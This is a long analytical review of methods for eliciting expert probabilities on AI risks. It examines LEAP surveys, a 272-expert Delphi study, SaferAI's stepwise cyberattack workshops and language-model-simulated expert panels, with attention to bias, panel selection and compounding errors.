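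Across the first three surveys, individual uncertainty accounted for 49% of the variation in experts' forecasts and disagreement for 51%. Disagreement accounted for a much larger share than in the economists' growth forecasts, probably because the experts had less history to base many of their forecasts on. For example, a quarter of the experts expected drugs discovered with AI to earn most of the revenue from newly approved American drugs in 2040, while another quarter expected them to earn less than 10%.

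Murphy and colleagues found that profession explained little of this disagreement. Differences between computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers were small and rarely statistically significant, though with only 68 economists and 76 people from industry, the study could have missed some real differences. The experts did differ from the public: they expected AI to assist with 18% of American work hours by 2030, while the public expected 10%. They also differed from the heads of leading AI companies, who predicted human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029. Most of the panel rejected those dates, which suggests that recruiting from every profession doesn't ensure that a panel includes every strongly held view.

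LEAP also provides a second sample of economists. In February 2026 its members answered a shortened version of the survey by Karger and colleagues. The median economist on LEAP gave rapid progress a 20% chance, compared with 10% in the original study. That difference is larger than the one between economists and AI professionals within either survey. It may reflect recruitment or the months between the surveys, as most of the original study took place before February. The two groups of economists made similar forecasts of growth in 2030 under rapid progress, at 3.0% and 3.3%.

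Following the same individuals removes that ambiguity. In June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute published a comparison of the answers that 264 experts and superforecasters gave to the same question nine months apart. They rated how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where credit cards are a 7 and electricity is an 8. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which roughly halved the gap between them. New recruits can't explain these changes, but people who stay on a panel may still differ from those who leave, and answering months of questions about AI may influence how they think.

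The same survey asked about artificial general intelligence, defined roughly as AI that outperforms nearly all professionals at non-physical work at a reasonable cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panel members would agree before 2100 that it existed, and a median date of 2050 if that happened. Because the 2050 date is conditional, the chance by 2050 is only half of 80%, or 40%. The experts' other answers imply that the chance reaches 50% in about 2057.

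Results can reveal errors shared by the members of a standing panel. At the end of 2025, LEAP's median expert forecast that the best AI score on a set of hard programming problems would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. After that survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. The three groups probably shared an error in spring 2026 too, when they closely agreed on the length of software tasks that AI would manage by the end of the year. Their medians were 3 to 3.5 hours, but METR had measured a model at three hours and six minutes before the survey closed.

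LEAP has also asked about disasters. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert put the chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 2% if progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. The pace of progress affects this forecast much more than it affected the forecasts of economic growth. If every other outcome carried the same 2% risk as slow progress, a 10% chance of rapid progress would imply a total risk of 2.8%, and a 20% chance would imply 3.6%. Using the sample of economists that gave rapid progress the higher chance, rather than the other sample, would thus raise the estimate by more than a quarter.

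The order of the groups also changed with the size of the disaster. For an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion in damage by 2050, the median probability was 70% among superforecasters, 62% among experts and 35% among the public.

### A vote share reported as a probability

The LEAP survey asked experts what percentage of panel members would choose each scenario at the end of 2030. In their first report on LEAP, Murphy and colleagues instead described the average expert's answer for the rapid scenario, 23%, as the chance that the world in 2030 would most closely match that scenario. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), a post on an online forum, pointed out the mismatch.

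A forecast of a vote share is not a probability. The same post gives the example of someone who expects 30% of the panel to choose the slow scenario. That person would answer 30% whether they were 51% or 99% sure of the vote.

Suppose an expert sees a 25% chance of rapid progress. They expect 70% of the panel to call progress rapid if it is, and 5% to call it rapid if it isn't. The expected vote share is 0.25 × 70% + 0.75 × 5%, or about 21%, but the most likely share is 5%. An expert could reasonably give either answer, though a reader wants to know the expert's probability of rapid progress, which is 25%.

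The institute corrected both its report and *Introducing LEAP*, the announcement of the panel. The report now says that the average expert thinks 23% of panel members will choose the rapid scenario. Karger and colleagues avoided the mistake in their survey by asking for the probability that a scenario would be an expert panel's most common choice.

Both questions still require people to predict what others will say, and experts can be bad at that. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey about whether computers will have conscious experiences, asked AI researchers and policy experts to predict their own group's median probability that such computers would exist by 2040. Their average prediction was 32%, but the median was 50%. Two participants remarked that the right answer depended on who took the survey.

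## A Delphi study of 272 experts on 24 AI risks

The Delphi method is one way to get probabilities for risks that have no long record. Panel members answer a questionnaire anonymously, see a summary of everyone's answers and often the reasons behind them, then answer again. After two or more rounds, the organisers combine the final answers. In late 2025, Saeri and colleagues used the method in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* to ask 272 people about 24 AI risks, including competition between developers.

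### The method's record

Rowe and Wright reviewed the experiments on Delphi in *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (1999). Delphi groups did better than a simple combination of separate answers in 12 studies, worse in two and equally well in two. They did better than groups that held ordinary discussions in five comparisons, worse in one and equally well in two. If the methods were equally good, a result of at least 12 to 2 would occur less than one time in a hundred, but a result of at least 5 to 1 would occur about one time in nine. The evidence that Delphi improves on separate answers is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it improves on ordinary discussion. Rowe and Wright found that Delphi had no consistent advantage over other structured procedures.

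The *Introduction to Paper and Commentaries on the Delphi Technique* notes that few studies had tested Delphi's accuracy and that many of those left out the relevant conditions. This makes it hard to tell which parts of the procedure affect its accuracy.

Graefe and Armstrong (2011) later compared four methods, with 227 participants and 11 groups for each method. Some groups met face to face, some used Delphi, and some traded in a prediction market, where the price of a bet serves as the forecast. The rest were nominal groups, whose members write down their own answers before discussing them. Across ten factual questions, the methods did not differ significantly in accuracy. Delphi matched the meetings on eight questions and beat them on two. But the task gave members no separate information to share, which removes one of the main reasons to exchange views. Also, 11 groups per method are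 too few to rule out a modest difference.

Experiments on feedback have also produced conflicting results. *The power of social influence on estimation accuracy* (2015) cites a 2005 study by Rowe, Wright and McColl in which people became more accurate after seeing either statistics or arguments from the rest of the group. It also cites a 2011 study by Lorenz and colleagues in which groups shown statistics were no more accurate than people who saw nothing.

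### Moving towards the majority

Feedback makes a panel more accurate only if the people who are wrong change their answers more than the people who are right. Suppose 100 people answer a yes-or-no question, 60 of them wrongly. If 30% of the minority and 10% of the majority switch after seeing the split, 12 people abandon the right answer and six adopt it, so the number who are right falls from 40 to 34. If good reasons sway people more than the size of the majority does, so that 30% of those who are wrong switch and 10% of those who are right do, the number who are right rises to 54.

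Anonymity doesn't prevent the first result, because members can still see where most answers lie. In *Improving the Delphi process*, Bolger and Wright conclude from research in social psychology that some pressure towards consensus remains. They add that panelists may treat a colleague's confidence as a sign of status, even when confidence is a poor guide to expertise. Wright and Rowe, in *Group-based judgmental forecasting*, think people are most likely to change their minds appropriately when the group is varied and the procedure protects minority opinions.

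That is an argument for mixed panels, but there is little direct evidence that they forecast better. *Virtuous opinion change in structured groups* (Bolger, Rowe and colleagues, 2023) cites Hussler and colleagues for the idea that a wider range of opinions may make a panel more accurate, and reports an experiment on group size and diversity. In it, 252 people recruited online answered ten yes-or-no questions about upcoming events and gave a reason for each answer. For each question, they then saw six to 18 answers that other people had given earlier, two thirds of which always contradicted their own, and could revise their answer. The researchers randomly varied how many answers people saw, and whether each side came with one reason or three different ones.

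Showing people three reasons instead of one did not significantly affect how often they changed their minds overall. The number of answers affected how often they did so, but not how much their accuracy improved. People who scored high on a test of open-minded thinking changed their minds more often, but people who started out less confident did not. Bolger and colleagues varied the reasons but not the professions of the people who gave them, and their participants were not experts. The experiment therefore does not show whether a panel of engineers and economists would forecast AI better than a panel of engineers alone.

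Panels can also change because people leave. OTexts' *The Delphi method*, part of an online forecasting textbook, warns that dropout becomes more likely with more rounds. If the people who leave hold unusual views, the remaining answers will look more alike even if nobody has changed their mind. Dropout can also shift the average. Suppose 79 of 100 members stay and average 15%, while the 21 who left would have averaged 5%. The full panel's mean would have been 12.9%, so dropout raised the mean by about two percentage points.

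### Four ways onto the panel

Saeri and colleagues accepted anyone with at least two years in a relevant role, or at least three substantive contributions to research on AI governance and risk. They emailed people in a database of conference attendees, authors and professional contacts, asked participants to nominate colleagues, published a self-nomination form, and approached others through professional networks.

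Of the 826 people invited through the database and colleagues' nominations, 163 (20%) completed the survey, a much higher rate than the 3% in the survey of economists and AI professionals. The other 109 panelists (40%) presumably came through the public form and the networks, where nobody knows how many people saw the invitation. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who nominate themselves for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than other experts. A simple check would be to compare their answers with those of the people invited by email, but the paper doesn't report this comparison.

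The panel covered 37 countries, though 79% of those who gave a region were in North America or Europe. Of the 227 who named a type of employer, 156 worked at universities or other research organisations, 12 in government and nine at companies developing the most advanced AI. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the study, adds that the panel included risk managers from banks and other large companies.

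Of the 272 experts, 214 (79%) completed all three rounds, which ran from September to November 2025. If the 58 who did not finish had much lower estimates than the rest, the published averages could be a little too high, as in the example above. They could equally have been more worried than average, or simply have had less time.

### The estimates for drivers and harms

For each risk, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or damage on the scale of a global collapse of democracy. The experts divided the points once for a future in which organisations and governments continue as they are, and once for a future with "pragmatic and cost-effective" efforts to reduce the risks.

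The table gives the average probability of catastrophic harm by 2030 for the five risks with the highest average severity. "Dangerous capabilities" are abilities such as deception, hacking or weapons design that could lead to mass harm. "Competitive dynamics" means a race that makes developers or states more likely to release unsafe systems.

| Risk | People rating it | Business as usual (95% interval) | With mitigation |
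|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 21.5% (16.9% to 26.4%) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 21.0% (15.1% to 27.5%) | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 80 | 18.0% (12.1% to 24.8%) | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 68 | 16.6% (12.0% to 21.6%) | 7% |
| False information | 71 | 12.8% (8.9% to 18.1%) | 5% to 10% |

The 16.6% for competitive dynamics is the probability that harm from competition reaches the top of the scale. It is therefore neither the probability of a race nor the probability of a catastrophe if a race happens.

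The probability a person gives for a risk such as competition also depends on which harms they attribute to it. One participant raised their ratings after deciding that many severe outcomes could be traced back to competition. Another gave the lack of transparency in AI systems a low chance of harm because they counted its consequences under other risks. Two people who expect the same future could therefore give very different probabilities for the same risk.

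The 24 risks overlap, so their probabilities shouldn't be added together. For example, a cyberattack by an unsafe system that a company had rushed to release would count under competitive dynamics, dangerous capabilities and possibly weapons and cyberattacks. Under business as usual, 18 of the risks had an estimated chance of catastrophe by 2030 of at least 10%. If those risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be at least 85%. Saeri and colleagues did not estimate this combined chance, and they warn against inferring from these figures that it is high.

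The response format may also have raised the estimates. Someone with no clear view may spread the points fairly evenly over the five levels, which puts about 20% on catastrophe. If a third of the raters did that and the rest gave 5%, the mean would be 10%. This could help explain why even the least alarming risks had an estimated chance of catastrophe of at least 5% under mitigation. The study could have tested this by giving a random half of the panel a version of the question with a different number of levels.

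Mitigation cut the estimate for competitive dynamics by more than half, and the one for dangerous capabilities by slightly less than half. This difference may not mean that competition is easier to control, because Saeri and colleagues kept their description of mitigation short on purpose, so one expert may have imagined an international treaty and another a few safety audits. Average severity on the five-point scale fell by between 0.36 and 0.53 points for every risk. Such a narrow range, across risks as different as scams and environmental harm, suggests that many experts took a standard amount off their first answer. One participant noticed a shift of about five percentage points and asked how much of it came from a bias towards round numbers.

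Saeri and colleagues argue that a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years would be intolerable under many risk frameworks. The probabilities they report are averages of panelists' beliefs, and *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) cautions that a Delphi study supports a claim about expert consensus "and nothing stronger". The experts disagreed sharply about the probability of catastrophe, so there was not even a consensus on it.

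The experts agreed more on who is vulnerable to each risk, at least at the extremes. The study counted a rating as consensus if at least 90% of answers were within one point of the median and a majority were exactly on it. Of the ratings with a median of "extremely vulnerable", 81% met this test, compared with 14% of those with a median of "moderately vulnerable". Part of this difference arises because a median of 5 on a five-point scale is possible only if about half the raters chose 5, while a median of 3 can come from a panel split between high and low answers.

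### Experts who choose their own fields

Panelists decided for themselves which of the 24 risks they knew enough about to rate. The number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. The average panelist claimed expertise in more than eight of the risks, so many of the specialists in a given risk were probably generalists who felt comfortable with it. *Forecasting* (2020), a broad review of forecasting methods, lists the difficulty of identifying real experts as a common problem with panels.

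This creates a selection effect within the panel, in addition to the one from recruitment. Saeri and colleagues accept that experts may be especially concerned about their own areas. For illustration, if the 204 panelists who did not rate competitive dynamics had rated it at 8% on average, the mean for all 272 would have been about 10% instead of 16.6%. If they had averaged 20%, the overall mean would have been about 19%.

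Experts who chose a field were not always worried about it. One who rated the risk that AI will pursue its own goals wrote that no existing AI was advanced enough to create goals. Another, who rated AI welfare, was more than 99.999% sure that there was nothing to worry about. Self-selection therefore probably raises some estimates more than others, and may lower a few.

One question went to the whole panel. Everyone could pick up to three risks that most concerned them over the next five years:

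| Risk | Share of panel choosing it |
|---|---|
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 26.8% |
| Power centralisation | 23.5% |
| Disinformation and influence | 22.1% |
| Loss of consensus reality | 21.6% |
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.6% |

If everyone had picked three risks at random, about 12.5% of the panel would have chosen each one, so even the most popular choice was picked only about twice as often as expected by chance. Three of the panel's top five concerns were also among the five risks that specialists rated most severe. Competitive dynamics ranked near the top for severity but was not among the top five concerns. Overreliance on AI ranked 8th for concern but 20th for severity.

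These differences can't be attributed solely to asking specialists instead of everyone, because the two questions also measured different things. A person can be very concerned about overreliance because it is already common and upsetting, without expecting it to kill a million people. The whole panel also includes the specialists. To isolate the effect of self-selection, Saeri and colleagues would have had to ask randomly chosen panelists to estimate the severity of risks outside their declared fields.

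### What changed between rounds

In the later rounds, participants saw charts of the earlier answers, the written comments, and a language model's summary of those comments. The medical trials with separate scores for patients and professionals suggest that how organisers present feedback can matter. The summary for AI pursuing its own goals began with the predictions of "concerned experts" and included the view that AI has no real goals only near the end. One participant then quoted that view from the summary and argued against it. Nobody tested whether the opposite order would have produced different ratings.

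The paper and its supplement report only the final averages, so readers can't tell how far the estimates moved between rounds. The supplement includes comments from people who changed their minds. One had rated schools "minimally" vulnerable to risks from interacting AI systems, and changed this to "highly" after reading other people's arguments. Another changed their rating of general-purpose AI developers from "highly" to "primarily" responsible for protecting human autonomy.

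Most of the changes described in these comments were increases, which would fit group polarization but is weak evidence for it. Saeri and colleagues chose the comments because they were clear and representative of the reasoning, not to show how ratings changed. Nearly all of the changes also concern vulnerability or responsibility, not the probability of harm.

Other panelists kept ratings that differed from the majority's. One still rated every type of organisation as at least highly vulnerable to false information, while recognising that this might not be the consensus. Another still rated regulators as minimally responsible for fraud, comparing them to judges, who are not responsible for the crimes they try. Some of this stability may reflect convenience more than conviction, because the questionnaire automatically filled in each person's earlier answers and only changing them took effort.

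Saeri and colleagues also don't break the estimates down by region, sector or profession. For a single driver, some of those groups would be very small. If employees of the leading AI companies were as likely as other participants to rate competitive dynamics, only two or three of the 68 people who rated it worked at those companies. By the same reasoning, about five were in Asia. One more member could change either group's average a great deal, although their views on an international AI race would be particularly useful.

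### One million deaths or 800 million

In the 2022 tournament, the AI experts' median probability of a catastrophe by 2030 was 0.35%. The Delphi estimate for dangerous capabilities is about 60 times that, and more than 2,000 times the superforecasters' median. But the tournament counted only events that kill more than a tenth of humanity, or about 800 million people, while the Delphi study's threshold was a million deaths.

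How much this matters depends on how quickly disasters become rarer as they get larger, which nobody knows for AI. Suppose there is a 20% chance of an AI disaster that kills at least a million people. If a disaster ten times as large is a tenth as likely, the chance of one that kills at least 800 million is 0.025%. If a disaster a hundred times as large is a tenth as likely, the chance is 0.7%. The tournament experts' 0.35% falls between the two, so the different thresholds could account for the whole gap between the two groups of experts.

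A catastrophe in the Delphi study also doesn't have to kill anyone. Some participants spread the $100 billion over five years and counted any harm that cost more than $20 billion a year. One wrote that AI financial scams had already passed that level. Another pointed out that a million software engineers on $100,000 salaries losing their jobs for a year would qualify, even if AI made society better off overall. Neither example would come close to meeting the tournament's definition. Someone who reads the scale this way could reasonably put the chance of catastrophe close to 100% and still expect no sudden disaster.

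The Delphi study also reports means, while the tournament reports medians. High answers, such as one participant's 40% for governance failure, raise a mean more than a median.

Saeri and colleagues recognise that their looser definition makes the comparison difficult. They say their results are broadly consistent with those from forecasting platforms, to within an order of magnitude. This is a loose standard, since a platform forecast of 2% would count as consistent with a Delphi estimate of 20%.

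A closer comparison is with the median LEAP expert, who gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage. If the risk were the same every year, that would be about 18% over five years, similar to the Delphi figures for the most severe risks. If both groups were equally worried, LEAP's figure should be higher, because its question covered every kind of AI risk and counted events with far fewer deaths. The Delphi panel may therefore have been more worried than LEAP's experts, but by far less than a factor of 60.

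### Assigning experts to panels at random

None of the AI surveys, tournaments and panels described so far randomly assigned experts to panels with different mixes of members. The experiment by Bolger and colleagues comes closest in design, but its participants were members of the public, who answered questions about current events.

The number of participants needed is one likely obstacle. Bolger and colleagues calculate that an ordinary Delphi experiment comparing panels of five with panels of nine would need 60 panels of each size, or 840 people, to detect a moderate effect reliably. By the same calculation, comparing two mixes of members in panels of nine would take 1,080 experts, about four times as many as Saeri and colleagues recruited. Bolger and colleagues used a design in which participants respond to answers collected earlier instead of to a live group. With that design, comparing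 two conditions takes about 120 people, plus perhaps 60 to supply the answers.

An AI version could collect estimates and reasons about competitive dynamics from engineers, economists and officials. Each new expert would make a first estimate, then see answers from either one profession or all three, chosen at random. Saeri and colleagues could have run a smaller test in their second round by randomly splitting the 68 raters of competitive dynamics into two halves and showing each half different feedback. Judging by the published interval, the two halves' averages could differ by nearly ten percentage points by chance alone. Measuring how much each person changed their first answer would remove much of that noise.

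Such an experiment would measure how members influence one another. Researchers don't need a new panel to study how the average depends on whose answers it includes. Everyone in the Delphi study gave a first estimate before seeing anyone else's, and Saeri and colleagues have made their data public. If the files link each answer to a round and a type of employer, an analyst could recalculate the first-round averages for panels with more officials or fewer academics.

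## Workshops that estimate the steps of an AI-enabled cyberattack

The Delphi panel judged each risk as a whole. In 2025 SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, instead split one kind of cyberattack into steps and asked a small panel about each step. Narrow questions are easier to answer, but multiplying the answers together compounds any bias the panel's members share.

### From one harm to a chain of questions

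SaferAI's models estimate the damage from one type of attack as a product:

expected damage per year = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × probability that an attempt succeeds × damage per success

For example, if 100 criminal groups each make 20 attempts a year, 5% of attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $500,000, the expected damage is $50 million a year.

The modellers then split the probability of success into a probability for each stage an attacker has to complete. They take the stages from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts attackers' methods into 14 tactics. In the simplest case, an attempt succeeds only if every stage does, so they multiply the stages' probabilities.

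For each quantity, experts see a baseline value that assumes attackers get no real help from AI. They then estimate how that value would change if attackers had an AI system of a given ability. SaferAI describes this ability by the hardest benchmark task the system can reliably solve. One benchmark is Cybench, a set of 40 hacking exercises, each listed with the time the fastest human team took to solve it.

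*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* acknowledges that dividing an attack into finer steps has a drawback. Experts who judge a broad stage can draw on everything they know about how such attacks turn out. When they judge a narrower step, each expert may picture a different method, and the combined answers may not describe any real attack.

### The IDEA protocol

IDEA stands for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. Experts first study the material and answer alone. For each quantity, they give the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value lies within the range.

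The four-part question is meant to reduce overconfidence by letting experts state how confident they are in their own range. Suppose two experts both give a range of 20% to 50% and a best guess of 30%, but one is 60% confident in the range and the other is 90% confident. The analyst fits a wider distribution to the first expert's answer, because that expert sees a 40% chance that the true value lies outside the range.

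The experts then see one another's answers and reasons, and discuss them to clear up ambiguous wording, share evidence and test arguments. They do not have to agree. Each expert answers again, and the analyst combines the second answers mathematically. SaferAI gives every expert equal weight, whereas Cooke's Classical Model would weight them by performance.

In SaferAI's main study, superforecasters ran the discussion and questioned the experts' reasons, since cybersecurity experts may have little practice with probabilities. Using superforecasters as moderators could also influence the estimates. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament were more sceptical about AI catastrophe than the domain experts, and a moderator who finds high estimates surprising may question them harder than low ones. SaferAI did not compare discussions with and without superforecasters.

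### Two groups in one workshop

*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot that covered a single step. Experts estimated the probability that a criminal group attacking a large company would successfully create and deploy malware. The organisers told them that the probability without AI was 25%, a figure from professional forecasters in another study.

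The organisers invited 20 experts and 11 accepted, but only seven answered every question in the two-hour online workshop. Murray and colleagues then dropped the answers of two people who had misread the question. The published estimates for the three hardest tasks come from five people. One participant also co-wrote the paper.

The organisers divided the experts into two groups, separating colleagues from the same organisation. For each of five Cybench tasks, experts had seven and a half minutes to read and answer, five minutes to discuss, and two and a half minutes to answer again. The table shows averages of their published answers.

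| Fastest human time on the hardest task the AI can solve | Group A: before discussion | Group A: after | Group B: before discussion | Group B: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 30% | 28% | 42% | 27% |
| 42 minutes | 43% | 42% | 27% | 28% |
| 2 hours 3 minutes | 40% | 39% | 30% | 30% |
| 4 hours 4 minutes | 52% | 58% | 34% | 33% |
| 5 hours 30 minutes | 70% | 72% | 38% | 38% |

Group B's 42% comes from one person who first answered 75% and then lowered it to 30%. The median revision was only one percentage point, while the gap between the groups reached 34 points on the last task.

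Group A reasoned that many criminals have limited skills, so an AI that could solve hard technical problems would help them a great deal. Group B reasoned that the exercises are isolated puzzles, while a real attack involves many connected problems. They also thought that few criminals know how to use AI well.

Discussion may have had more effect than the small revisions suggest, because talking about one task could influence the first answers on the next. On the last task, one member of group B wrote that the discussion had persuaded them to think less about how hard the task was and more about how closely it resembled a real network. But the groups may also have differed from the start. If five people with these final answers had been split at random into groups of three and two, without influencing one another, there would still have been a one in ten chance that every answer in one group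 exceeded every answer in the other. The pilot therefore can't show how much of the difference came from who was in each group and how much came from discussion. Either way, a workshop with only group A would have reported 72% for the most capable AI, and one with only group B would have reported 38%.

Everyone had seen the 25% baseline, which may have anchored group B in particular. Some participants also felt inclined to raise their estimate with each task, because the tasks came in order of difficulty. Giving a random half of the panel the tasks in a different order would have measured the effect of the ordering.

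### Nine experts and fifty estimates each

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) describes the main study, which covered a whole ransomware attack on a small business. Ransomware locks a victim's data until the victim pays. The organisers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. The pool of experts is small enough that three of the nine named participants in the pilot also co-wrote this later paper.

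Covering all ten quantities for this attack at five levels of AI ability would have required each expert to give 50 estimates, each with a range and a written reason. The organisers skipped quantities whose baseline probability was at least 85%. The method still takes weeks or months of part-time work, which probably favours people with flexible jobs or a strong interest in the subject.

The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, and their disagreement about quantities grew as the hypothetical AI became more capable. This may be partly because a probability can't exceed 100%, while the number of attackers has no such limit.

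Murray and colleagues also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their best guess was far from the group's average. The correlation varied from 0.08 to 0.8 across experts, with a mean of 0.38. So some people with unusual views were about as sure of themselves as people near the average. They may have been overconfident or known something the others didn't.

One expert apparently overlooked the baseline and gave a figure a third as large, and another gave the same answer for all five levels of AI ability. Because the nine members were weighted equally, one member's mistake affects a ninth of the evidence for that quantity.

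*Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) reports that, by its measure, the spread of the expert panel's answers fell by about a quarter between rounds, from 0.73 to 0.55. Most of the disagreement remained, as one would expect from a protocol that doesn't push for consensus.

### Evidence that the protocol improves accuracy

In the pilot paper, Murray and colleagues say the discussion phase makes answers more accurate, citing a 2016 study by Hanea, McBride and others. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* reports that researchers have used the protocol in environmental risk assessment and political science. Researchers can later check the answers to some questions in those fields. The cyber panels answered no such questions, so any claim that the protocol made their answers more accurate rests on results from other subjects.

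SaferAI ran one small check on its baselines. It asked a cybersecurity expert to review 12 probabilities, three of which the researchers had falsified along with the reasons for them. The expert objected to all three. This is reassuring about anchoring, but the check involved only one person, who was judging attacks carried out without AI. Wrong figures are easier to spot for familiar attacks than for an AI system that nobody has used.

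SaferAI's researchers hope to publish predictions before trials that measure how much AI helps people with cyber tasks. Such a trial could test a panel's predictions, as the laboratory study of novices tested forecasts about biology. Until then, the main reason to use IDEA in cybersecurity is that collecting private answers before and after a discussion is a sensible precaution.

### How a small lean compounds

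Suppose an attack has five steps, and a panel with no bias would give each a 60% chance of success. The table shows the effect of a panel's estimates being ten percentage points lower or higher at every step.

| Panel | Each step | All five steps |
|---|---|---|
| Leans low | 50% | 3.1% |
| No lean | 60% | 7.8% |
| Leans high | 70% | 16.8% |

Ten-point errors at each step make the high-leaning panel's final probability more than twice the unbiased one and over five times the low-leaning one, though no reviewer would call 70% absurd for a single step. If the high-leaning panel also overestimates the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker and the damage per successful attack by 20% each, its estimate of total damage is 3.7 times the unbiased figure.

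Random errors distort the product much less than errors in the same direction. If the estimate for each step were equally likely to be ten percentage points too high or too low, independently of the others, the errors would partly cancel and the product would typically be off by about 38%, compared with 116% when every estimate is ten points too high. Splitting a risk into steps therefore protects well against isolated mistakes but magnifies a panel's general optimism or pessimism.

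The result also depends on whether analysts average the experts' answers before or after multiplying the steps together. If one expert gives 50% for each of five steps and another gives 70%, averaging their answers at each step gives 60%, and so 7.8% for the whole attack. SaferAI instead simulates the attack many times and uses a single expert's answers in each run. In this example, that would give 10%, the average of 3.1% and 16.8%, and about five sixths of it would come from the more worried expert. In the ransomware study, the mean of the experts' total risk was higher than at least three quarters of the simulated results, a sign that a minority of very high values was pulling it up.

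Multiplying the probabilities of the steps also gives a wrong estimate if experts forget that the steps are linked. Suppose half of all attackers are skilled and succeed at each of five steps 90% of the time, while the rest succeed 30% of the time. The average success rate is 60% per step, and multiplying five of these together gives 7.8%. But 30% of attacks would succeed, because the attackers who get past the first step are mostly the skilled ones. SaferAI asks experts to assume that the previous step succeeded. An expert who does this correctly would say 60% for the first step, 75% for the second and 84% for the third. If half the panel follows the instruction and half forgets it, the two halves will give different estimates even if they agree about the attackers.

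The models omit other links entirely. For example, more criminals would probably attempt an attack if it became more likely to work. In a reply to a reader of the online post *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, one of the modellers calls independence a limiting assumption but points out that modelling the links would require experts to estimate even more numbers. Jackson and colleagues note that ten quantities have 45 pairs that might be correlated.

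### Panels simulated by language models

Jackson and colleagues' paper draws on a 2026 workshop of 22 specialists in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance. Participants said that meaningful estimates require experts with deep knowledge of both AI and the danger in question, and that such experts are especially rare. They saw forecasters as a partial substitute. Some distrusted simulated experts, which are language models told to answer as a particular kind of specialist, but interest in testing them was strong. SaferAI had already built simulated experts, and four of its staff co-wrote the paper.

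Lorenz and Fritz used language models to simulate panels of five people. The instructions gave each simulated member a background, such as ten years of defending networks or a career in intelligence. The panels followed the Delphi method, and another language model summarised their answers between rounds. These panels only estimate quantities that somebody else has chosen, unlike AI agents that propose new risks.

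Nobody knows the true probability that an attack with a future AI will succeed, so Lorenz and Fritz first tested the panels on questions with known answers. They hid one AI agent's score on a cybersecurity benchmark and asked a panel to predict it from the other agents' scores. Across three benchmarks, panels run on GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 were off by 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points on average. Guessing the average of the other scores gave errors of 12 to 20 points.

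The predictions were useless on two of the three benchmarks when the researchers hid the names of the agents and the benchmark. Revealing the agents' names accounted for most of the improvement. The language models' training evidently included information about which AI systems were stronger, which is different from information about how criminals behave. The members' ranges contained the true score only 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the benchmark.

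Lorenz and Fritz then compared the panels with the two human groups from the malware pilot, whose averages had differed by 16.6 percentage points across the five tasks. The GPT-5.1 panel was 5 points from group A, and the Opus 4.1 panel was 12.8 points from it, mostly higher. The match with group A is weaker support for the panels than it looks, because a panel that matches group A must differ from group B, and nobody knows which group was right. In earlier experiments, estimates from SaferAI's own simulated experts had agreed with those of the more cautious humans.

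SaferAI's comparison on the ransomware attack shows that two panels can give similar probabilities and still differ greatly on total risk, because they estimate quantities differently. Murray and colleagues used five simulated experts run on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Their probabilities were within 6% of the human panel's on average, but some of their quantities were up to 70% lower. The human panel's estimate of the increase in total risk was sometimes more than ten times the simulated experts' estimate. Differences in quantities can produce a gap that large because the quantities are multiplied together. If the estimates for attackers, attempts and damage are each 55% lower, the total is about 11 times smaller. The simulated experts also sometimes expected a more capable AI to help attackers less, which their instructions should have ruled out.

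Fritz, a co-author of the ransomware study, and Lorenz retested its questions on two simulated panels. The panels' estimates were also close to the human medians for probabilities but diverged from them for the numbers of attackers and attempts. Both panels estimated ransom sizes below the baseline. Their written reasoning showed that most members had started from $165,000, which is the briefing's 30% chance that a victim pays multiplied by its average payment of $550,000. After the researchers clarified the question, the GPT-5.1 panel came within 6% of the human median.

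A human panel would not have reconvened so quickly to answer a clearer question. But if researchers look for misunderstandings only where the simulated and human answers differ, their corrections will tend to bring the two sets of answers closer together, and they will miss misunderstandings that happen to produce agreement.

### Five personas with one training history

Simulated panels make it easy to vary the mix of participants. An organiser could run a hundred panels with more officials or fewer engineers, hide the baseline from half of them, and reverse the order of the tasks. As described earlier, a similar Delphi experiment with real panels of nine would need about a thousand experts.

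Changing a language model's persona barely changes its answers. In the ransomware study, different personas run on the same model differed by 2.4 percentage points in the first round and by 0.5 points after seeing the summary. The same persona run on different models differed by 4.8 points at first and 4.4 afterwards. For the malware pilot, Lorenz and Fritz replaced the five specialists with five identical superforecasters, and the averages moved by no more than 3 points. An organiser who wants different opinions should therefore change the language model before changing the personas.

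Adding members can't make up for a shared training history. If the errors of any two members have a correlation of *r*, a panel of *n* is worth this many independent members:

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

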